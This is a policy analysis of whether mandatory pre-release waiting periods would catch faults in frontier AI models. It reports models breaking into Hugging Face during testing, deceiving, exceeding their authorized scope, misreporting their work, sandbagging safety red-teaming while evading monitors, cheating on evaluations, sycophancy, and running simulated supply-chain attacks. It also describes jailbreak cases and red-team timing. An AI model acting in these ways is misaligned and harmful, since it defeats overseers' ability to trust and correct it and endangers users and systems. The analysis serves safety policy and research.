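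Hobbhahn's argument became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's models, during safety testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. AISI also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Longer testing therefore carries some risk unless the testers can keep the model contained, so a rule that requires more testing should probably also set standards for the test environment.

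### What the tests have stopped

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a test stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was meant to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That made its faults more serious, since a person who leaves a model to work alone is not there to catch them.

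Saachi Jain of OpenAI said the company scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI does not appear to have said how long the tests took.

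Supporters of a release standard can fairly cite this case as evidence. OpenAI already had tests for the behavior, the model failed them, and the company held it back even though no law required a waiting period.

But the case also shows how much such a standard depends on the company applying it. OpenAI chose the tests and decided what counted as a failure. It had also launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and two smaller GPT-6 models later that month, which made it easier to shelve a successor. A company that had just fallen behind a rival might have judged the same scores more leniently.

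OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, makes the standard look less strict. It came out on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation of GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. That resembles one of the two faults that led to the cancellation. The fault may well have been milder this time, but customers have to rely on OpenAI's judgment that it was mild enough for release.

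Test results delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra but did not prevent it. OpenAI's internal evaluations could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so nobody outside the company can say how many days the finding added. By launch, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level, and it released the model with stronger safeguards.

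Another unreleased model was among those involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, according to Fortune (2026). It was stopped by an accident during testing rather than by a test result.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is the best-documented case of an outside evaluator getting a safeguard changed. SecureBio tests whether a model will help someone evade the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. Earlier pre-release models had refused all such requests, even with their safety classifiers switched off. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them. In some cases it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, although the same advice might have worked for the dangerous sequence.

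SecureBio received the model on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings on October 30, so finding the fault took at most four days. The repair took about a week. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and the repaired version refused every request. The public was never fully exposed to the fault, because versions with the classifiers on refused all the requests throughout. The repair still mattered because a jailbreak could get past the classifiers and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted users.

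A short wait suits this kind of case fairly well. The weakness was already in the model, a small specialist team found it without the public's help, and 14 days would have been enough to find and fix it. However, the existing arrangement had already allowed enough time, and the launch came 11 days after the updated versions arrived. A compulsory wait would have helped only if OpenAI had called in SecureBio later or not at all.

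OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller version were easier to jailbreak than earlier models, so it made them refuse high-risk requests more readily. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for reporting this plainly but judged that the change only partly mitigated the problem.

Test findings often change little about a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with AISI's question about the simulated attacks still open, and it released GPT-5.6 Sol after METR had detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. Either decision may have been reasonable. OpenAI said Astra respected security limits better than its predecessor, so holding it back would have left people using a model that was worse in that respect. But these cases show that having time to find a fault is not enough unless someone is willing or obliged to act on it.

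### Tests and repairs that nobody hears about

Chen's list includes only models with a published testing duration, and he warns that they may not be typical. Companies can also withhold their testers' names. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed developers about outside testing and allowed them to answer that it had happened but that they preferred not to identify the testers. OpenAI named its testers and said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

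Gaps in published evaluations are hard to interpret. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but none of GPT-6 Astra, which came out between them. OpenAI may not have offered access, METR may have declined it, or METR may have done work it did not publish.

Even a published evaluation may be incomplete. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public material. METR warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. Lawrence Chan, a former METR employee, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on a company's "good side" because access is voluntary. A law that guaranteed access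 would ease that pressure even if it didn't delay release.

Unpublished repairs are probably the largest gap in the public record. The public knows about the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra because SecureBio described it on December 2, 15 days after the launch. Otherwise, users would have seen only a model that refused every request. Developers presumably fix many faults privately, so a count of cancelled launches and published repairs understates what testing already achieves. Legislators also cannot work out how much more an extra 30 days would catch, because nobody outside the companies knows how quickly testers found those faults.

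## Jailbreaks found after release

Jailbreaks often come to light within days of a release. A short mandatory wait would help mainly by giving skilled testers the finished safeguards before release and leaving developers time to repair and retest them. In most of the cases below, a few skilled people found the jailbreak in hours or days, and some of them were already testing before launch.

The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which the public could use for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced it off the market.

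### The testing before Fable 5's launch

Anthropic had good reason to expect attacks on Fable 5. The model has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organizations spent thousands of hours trying to break them. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

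A public bounty accounted for about 1,000 of those hours. By June 5 the participants had made roughly 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each working on only one fairly simple task. A private bounty drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

These numbers offer only limited reassurance. The public participants attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as similar but not identical to Fable 5's. Unlike real attackers, participants in both bounties couldn't rewind a conversation after the classifier blocked it, and they couldn't run highly automated attacks because they had no access to the developer interface.

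AISI tested the final launch version of the cyber safeguards and made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI described its testing window as "compressed" and was still testing when the model launched.

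Another tester, ALICE, could not complete any of its attack tasks, but it noticed that the classifiers were inconsistent about borderline requests, which are useful to both attackers and defenders. Amazon's finding later came from requests of this kind.

### Three days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to share a report on a jailbreak, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

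Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The model refused an explicit request for a security review but did much of the same work when the researchers presented it as ordinary programming help, according to Kahn (2026) in *‘Fix this code’*.

On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m., the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that night.

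Anthropic then trained a new safety classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained at launch that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after it was withdrawn.

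A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected. Anthropic says the government also helped test the safeguards before launch. Officials still learned of the problem from a phone call two days after launch, so more notice alone would probably not have helped them learn of it sooner.

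### A serious hole or a minor finding

Officials thought the jailbreak was serious and Anthropic's response was worse. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix it or withdraw the model, and the chief executive had refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks thought the matter was easy to resolve. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

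The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays a report by the news outlet Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. It was unclear what evidence they had. If they were right, a wait before release would have been valuable, because a later patch cannot undo an attack.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

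Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, agreed and argued that defenders need AI to find and repair faulty code in exactly this way. In an open letter, about 100 security professionals called on the government to rescind the controls and pointed out that other models could do similar work.

The view that the jailbreak was minor is more convincing about the harm, because an attacker blocked from using Fable 5 this way could have got the same results from a weaker model. However, Anthropic's comparison covers only the outputs in Amazon's report, and officials were worried about what else the technique might get a model as strong as Mythos to do.

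Anthropic says in a later post that its classifiers are meant to block the automatic generation of exploits. The exploit code therefore seems to be at least one case in which they failed, though the failure was probably harmless.

Moussouris also said that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If the 99% figure is accurate, she was wrong that it couldn't be fixed, but the extra false alarms suggest that the fix did make the model worse for defenders.

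### Four measures of severity

The two sides had no common scale for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted one for cyber jailbreaks, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four measures:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
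- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the result if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as level 0, or "informational".

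Amazon's technique would presumably score high for ease and discoverability because it was simple. But if weaker models can do everything it unlocked, its capability gain is zero and the other scores don't count. An official who believed that it gave access to Mythos's special abilities would assign it a much higher level. The scale would not have ended the argument in June, but it would have narrowed it to what the jailbroken model could do that other models could not, which experts can test.

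Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This gives supporters of a long wait an argument that doesn't depend on testing. A jailbreak of the most capable model is most dangerous on launch day and becomes less dangerous as defenders get better tools and other models catch up. A 90-day wait could therefore reduce the harm even from jailbreaks that nobody finds during the wait. The reduction would be smaller if the law delayed every developer's new models by 90 days, because other models would then catch up more slowly.

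Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave support the new scale in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), but they want jailbreaks graded by an independent body rather than by the model's own developer. They point out that companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, which gives companies a reason to understate what the testers find. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards for several developers.

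### How much searching it takes

Fable 5 is hard to draw conclusions from because nobody knows how long Amazon spent looking for jailbreaks. Anthropic has run a clearer comparison of private and public testing on Constitutional Classifiers, the design on which it later modeled Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

In the private round, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight levels to beat. In those seven days, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them beat all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

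The two rounds took a similar amount of total effort, but the public did its testing in far fewer days. Together, the private testers averaged about 50 hours of work a day, and the public about 530. At the private testers' pace, 3,700 hours of work would have taken about 74 days. That would have fit within a 90-day wait, but a 30-day wait would have allowed only 1,500 hours.

The difference between one success and none could easily be luck, though. Anthropic had also changed the classifiers between the rounds to refuse fewer harmless questions, which may have made them easier to beat. The comparison is good evidence that hours of effort matter more than calendar days, but much weaker evidence that the public is better at finding jailbreaks than invited testers.

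UK AISI's records suggest that experts need far fewer hours. Its testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies (2025) said that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to seven hours between models released six months apart. This is the roughly 40-fold increase that AISI reports for biological misuse.

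However, protection varied by type of misuse. Davies said jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were barely more resistant than less capable ones, and he attributed the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards.

The 2026 figures do not show a continued rise in the time needed to develop a jailbreak. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

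The newest results are for GPT-5.6, which came out more widely in July. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI wrote in its system card that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Fable 5's safeguards held longer, but AISI warned against comparing safeguards by the time it spent on that model, because the testers had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

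A 14-day wait gives one expert ten working days, or about 80 hours, which is more than ten times as long as AISI needed to jailbreak GPT-5.5. A good team could therefore find a serious jailbreak in most models during even the shortest wait under discussion, or during a week of ordinary testing before launch.

### Other models broken within hours or days

Claims to have jailbroken a new model are common, and many come from vendors with a commercial interest in making models look unsafe. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, said it had jailbroken xAI's Grok 4 two days after its release in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 within a day of its release that August. These claims are plausible given AISI's times, but vendors choose which successes to publicize.

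Soon after Fable 5 launched, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator made a similar claim, saying that they had "liberated" the model by using several AI agents together, and posted screenshots as evidence. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). The company said Pliny had talked the model out of some of its refusals but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

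Davies explains that jailbreaks keep appearing after release because a developer may put most of its effort into guarding against a small set of dangerous requests. The model then looks robust in the system card, but people on social media quickly get it to produce toxic content that the developer guarded against less. A longer wait would do little about these jailbreaks unless the developer also decided to guard against requests on more subjects.

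Some frontier models have much stronger safeguards than others. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and estimated what each jailbreak would cost an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and that the testers found no universal jailbreak for either that would cost less than about $14,000. The testers jailbroke the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and the estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. A uniform waiting period would delay all four equally, although Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 needed more work than the other two.

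Automated attacks also found weaknesses in Fable 5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested it and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Both models resisted most of them, but the remaining weaknesses were larger than the overall averages suggested. The study is dated June 2026, when Fable 5 was on the market for only three days, so the researchers must have attacked it very quickly unless they had private access.

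### The four questions

For each case, the table lists how soon the problem surfaced, whether it was already in the finished product, who found it, and whether a waiting period would have helped.

| Case | Time after release | Already there? | Who found it | Would a wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Amazon's technique | Two days or less | Yes | A corporate research team | 14 days could have found it, and 30 could have repaired it too |
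| Fable 5, Pliny's claim | A few days at most | Yes, though Anthropic says the classifiers held | One experienced hacker | Probably not, since Anthropic saw little to fix |
| Constitutional Classifiers challenge | Seven days or less | Yes | One of 339 participants | Perhaps 90 days, at the private testers' pace |
| GPT-5.5, AISI's jailbreak | Found in an evaluation | Yes | Expert testers, in six hours | 14 days, mainly to check the repair |
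| GPT-5.6, AISI's jailbreaks | Found before release | Yes, until OpenAI blocked them | Expert testers, some within hours | Only by allowing more rounds of repair |
| Grok 4 and GPT-5, vendor's claims | One or two days | Probably | A security company | 14 days, if the vendor had access |

The answer for Amazon's technique assumes that researchers like Amazon's would have been testing the model during the wait. Amazon's researchers reported the technique within two days of the release, and Anthropic restored access 19 days after the shutdown. If the repair needed all 19 days, a 14-day wait would have been too short. But Anthropic spent some of that time reviewing the evidence with the government, and it might have trained the new classifier sooner without the dispute over export controls.

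It might also not have trained one. Anthropic considered the finding minor, and its post on the classifiers lists fixing simple flaws in code among the harmless uses they are not meant to block. If a tester had reported the same technique during a quiet 30-day wait, the company could reasonably have noted it and launched on schedule.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper also reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A waiting period is of little use if nobody at the company reads such reports.

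### Days, attackers and access

Access to the real safeguards seems to have mattered more than the number of attackers. AISI's small team had the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards and made progress within hours, while participants in the much larger public bounty had a substitute model and less freedom in how they attacked. The comparison is rough, because AISI first sought answers to single questions while the bounty required complete tasks, and AISI's testers were probably more skilled than the average bounty participant.

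Trajectory Labs, another of Anthropic's outside testers, had developed an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and then needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. Testers who get the final version two days before launch could easily conclude that it had defeated their attack, when they hadn't had time to rework it. This is a strong reason to start the waiting period only when both the weights and the classifiers are final. Even a 14-day wait would then have covered the five days Trajectory Labs needed.

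Having more people look for jailbreaks probably helps most against the strongest safeguards, where success is rare and different people try different things. But a developer can automate some of that search without waiting. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks before releasing the model. That would take about three days on 10,000 processors. AISI's experts still found jailbreaks in every round, so a large automated search doesn't replace expert testing.

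Calendar time matters most after a jailbreak is found. A configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying OpenAI's repair to GPT-5.5. Two extra weeks should be enough to resolve such a routine problem and repeat a test that took six hours. Developers can also apply what they learn to the next model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

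More rounds of testing will not produce a model that nobody can jailbreak. AISI expected further work on GPT-5.6 to find attacks similar to those OpenAI had just blocked, and Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand only "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Such experts would therefore probably find a new weakness in almost any frontier model during a 14-day wait. If each repair restarted the wait, the developer might never be allowed to release the model. Otherwise, the last repair could reach the public untested.

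## Misbehavior and abilities noticed after release

Even without an attacker to jailbreak it, a model can treat ordinary users badly or turn out to have abilities that nobody had measured. In the best-known cases, misbehavior became public within days of the launch, and testers had often noticed something wrong beforehand. Unexpected abilities can take longer to appear, mostly because nobody has yet given the model the right task or enough time to do it.

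### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. It also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes from Bloomberg.

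OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for the kind of answer that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The tests before launch gave little warning. Results from offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions and no live users, were generally good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Neither kind of test measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems. The best warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before launch. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style and did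 not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good test results against these few testers' concerns and launched the update.

OpenAI spent the next two days watching how people used the model, and by Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Although the fault was noticed within three days and removed after about five, many people were exposed to it, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

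A larger trial would probably not have caught the model's sycophancy. The trial counted user approval as success, and flattery wins approval, so testing with ten times as many users would only have measured approval more precisely. A few experts with a test for sycophancy could have found the fault without involving the public. OpenAI now tries to predict misbehavior by running new models on old conversations, which might have helped.

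This case supports a fixed wait more than it first appears to. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold a popular update because of a hunch. A mandatory 14-day wait would have delayed the update anyway, so the company might as well have used the time to find out why the model felt wrong. It might still have found nothing. Although nobody publishes a count, testers presumably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine.

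The waiting period would also have to cover updates. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the April version, so a rule that covered only new models would not have applied to that version. Covering updates would be burdensome, because OpenAI had made five major ones since the launch, or about one every ten weeks. At that pace, a 90-day wait would still be holding back each update when the next one was ready.

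Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics were good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try models early and give feedback. It seems to have kept its promise to let behavior block a launch. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation even before internal use, and it later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior. Release standards can therefore improve after a failure, though in 2025 the public was exposed to the failure before OpenAI made these changes.

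### Bing's early warnings

The warning came much earlier in an older case, that of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The company opened a preview to a limited set of users on February 7, 2023. By February 16, users had posted screenshots of the chatbot insisting that the year was 2022 and telling someone who disagreed that they had "not been a good user". Others reported that it had given advice on hacking a Facebook account and told a racist joke, according to The Jakarta Post (2023). The problem became famous through a long conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose.

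Microsoft had already tested a version called Sydney in India and, according to Digital Trends, Indonesia. On November 23, 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on the company's support forum that Sydney had said "you are irrelevant and doomed", as Fortune (2023) reported. When Gupta tried to give feedback, the chatbot answered, "I do not need or want your feedback." According to Willison (2023), the thread showed all the misbehavior that users encountered in February, including arguing and gaslighting.

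The complaint came 76 days before the preview opened. Microsoft seems to have noticed at least some such reports. The Star (2023) reported that the company had spent months adjusting its chatbot models to fix aggressive responses dating back to November. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, described the replies from India as showing the same kind of belligerence that American users later encountered.

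Microsoft described Sydney as a feature based on earlier models, so Gupta may not have been talking to the version that launched. But Microsoft knew from the complaint what to look for, and a few testers holding long conversations with the final version could probably have found the fault within 14 days. Microsoft's first fix was a simple limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, because long conversations confused the chatbot, according to Endicott in *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*.

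However, Microsoft already had more than two months between the complaint and the preview, and another 30 days might have made no difference. A rule requiring the company to publish complaints from its trials, or to answer them before launch, would have addressed the failure more directly.

### Grok and changes after release

In July 2025, the Grok chatbot posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, said that a software update on the night of July 7, not the language model itself, had caused the behavior. The update reintroduced old instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. When those posts were extremist, Grok's replies often were too. The update was live for about 16 hours.

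A waiting period before the model's release could not have caught this fault, because it did not exist yet. Users noticed it within a day of the update, and only a few were needed to find it because the replies were public and hard to miss. A tester who had tried the new instructions on a few hostile posts would probably have seen the problem within an hour.

A legislature could extend the waiting period to changes in a chatbot's system prompt, the instructions it runs under, but that would also delay fixes. OpenAI's first fix for sycophancy was a new system prompt, which it introduced on the night of April 27. A 14-day wait would have delayed it until May 11. The law would need an exception for urgent fixes, and a developer could call many changes urgent. Requiring a short set of tests before each change seems better, as long as the developer can restore the previous version at any time.

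### Misbehavior in 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, provides two more recent cases. The first is its attacks on simulated software projects, which AISI was still investigating at launch. OpenAI had promoted Astra as good at "respecting task boundaries", and Gooding found the contrast comical in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

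On September 29, Constantin (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations, compared with at most 12% in the launch-day results. The two rates may come from different versions of the exercise, so the increase is not necessarily new information about the model. Still, the higher figure came out 26 days after launch, and a 30-day wait would have given AISI about that long to finish its work before anyone could buy the model.

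In the second, more worrying case, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on AI safety research, including red teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly failed to detect it. Kovacs (2026) reported this in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* on November 5, 63 days after the launch. OpenAI may have noticed earlier, so the discovery came at most 63 days after release.

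The fault was probably in the finished model, and it appeared in the developer's own work, so it could be found without mass use. Given those dates, a 90-day wait could have exposed it before release, while 30 days might have been too short. But a wait would help only if staff were allowed to use the model during it. With better monitoring, the developer might also have found the fault sooner without any wait.

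This kind of fault undermines other safety work too. If a developer uses a model to attack its successor and the model performs below its ability, the attacks will be weaker, and the developer may conclude that the successor is safe. The fault can also make a model look less capable than it is.

### Why abilities surface late

Even when a model does try, a test measures only what it can do under particular conditions, including its prompt, its tools, how long it may work, and its agent software. Agent software is a program that lets the model plan, run commands, keep notes and try again after a mistake. The conditions can all improve after release while the weights stay the same, so users may get more out of a model in its third month than the developer's testers did before launch.

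A small improvement on each step can greatly raise a model's success rate on a long task. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot recover from an error. It would complete all 32 steps in about 3% of attempts, and a tester who ran it ten times would most likely see no successes. If better agent software raised the success rate for each step to 98%, the model would complete the attack about 52% of the time. The tester would seem to have discovered a new ability, although the success rate for each step had risen by only eight percentage points. Real models can recover from some errors, so their results would not match this calculation exactly.

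Training between a test and the release can also add abilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at first completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A newer checkpoint completed it in six of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. A waiting period that started at the older checkpoint could have ended before anyone learned of this ability.

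### A network with no planted way in

A 2026 result from the AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that discovering a model's abilities depends on having the right test. On December 1, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI had left a weak route for models to find in earlier networks of this kind. Zero Energy had stronger security and "no deliberately planted route to compromise", according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

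GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

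The conditions favored the models in some ways. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that the public versions have, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as though they already had a foothold in the network. But AISI considered the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but it might have succeeded with more time, more text to work with or different prompting.

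AISI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra came from testing a pre-release version from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model on November 17 with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. AISI published the result 14 days after the launch, so a 14-day wait would have given companies no time to act on it before release. A 30-day wait would have given them 16 days before the model was available, even with its safeguards on. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to reassess their defenses, but the model was already on the market by then.

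GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for 89 days when AISI published. Two days before the launch, OpenAI officials had told reporters that the model could find more security flaws than the company's best public model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026). But outsiders had not established how far its hacking skill went. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risk, reported perfect average scores on two sets of individual challenges, in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

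The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Irregular's hardened targets may have been tougher than Zero Energy, and AISI's setup error helped the models. But a perfect score shows only that a test has become too easy. Measuring GPT-6 Astra properly required a harder test, which AISI needed five months to design, build and secure. If AISI had started when it received the model, even a 90-day wait would have ended about two months too early.

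A tester who stopped every run after 24 hours would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures. Evaluators who get only three days with a model, as Apollo did with this one, do not have time for a second 43-hour run if the first shows that they need to change something.

### Old ciphers

The other notable abilities of autumn 2026 were harmless. On September 22, 19 days after GPT-6 Astra's launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier shared an account of how the model had broken an old message encrypted with the German Enigma machine (*GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, 2026). According to this account, Carter Leffer had only asked the model whether it could break any of the unsolved messages on a specialist website. It chose a promising one and guessed that a repeated place name, "ROSENOW", appeared in the text. It then wrote an Enigma simulator and a program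 to search for the key.

Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, used the same model to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours, and Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers, checked the solution. Tomokiyo said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September, some of them with Anthropic's models, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

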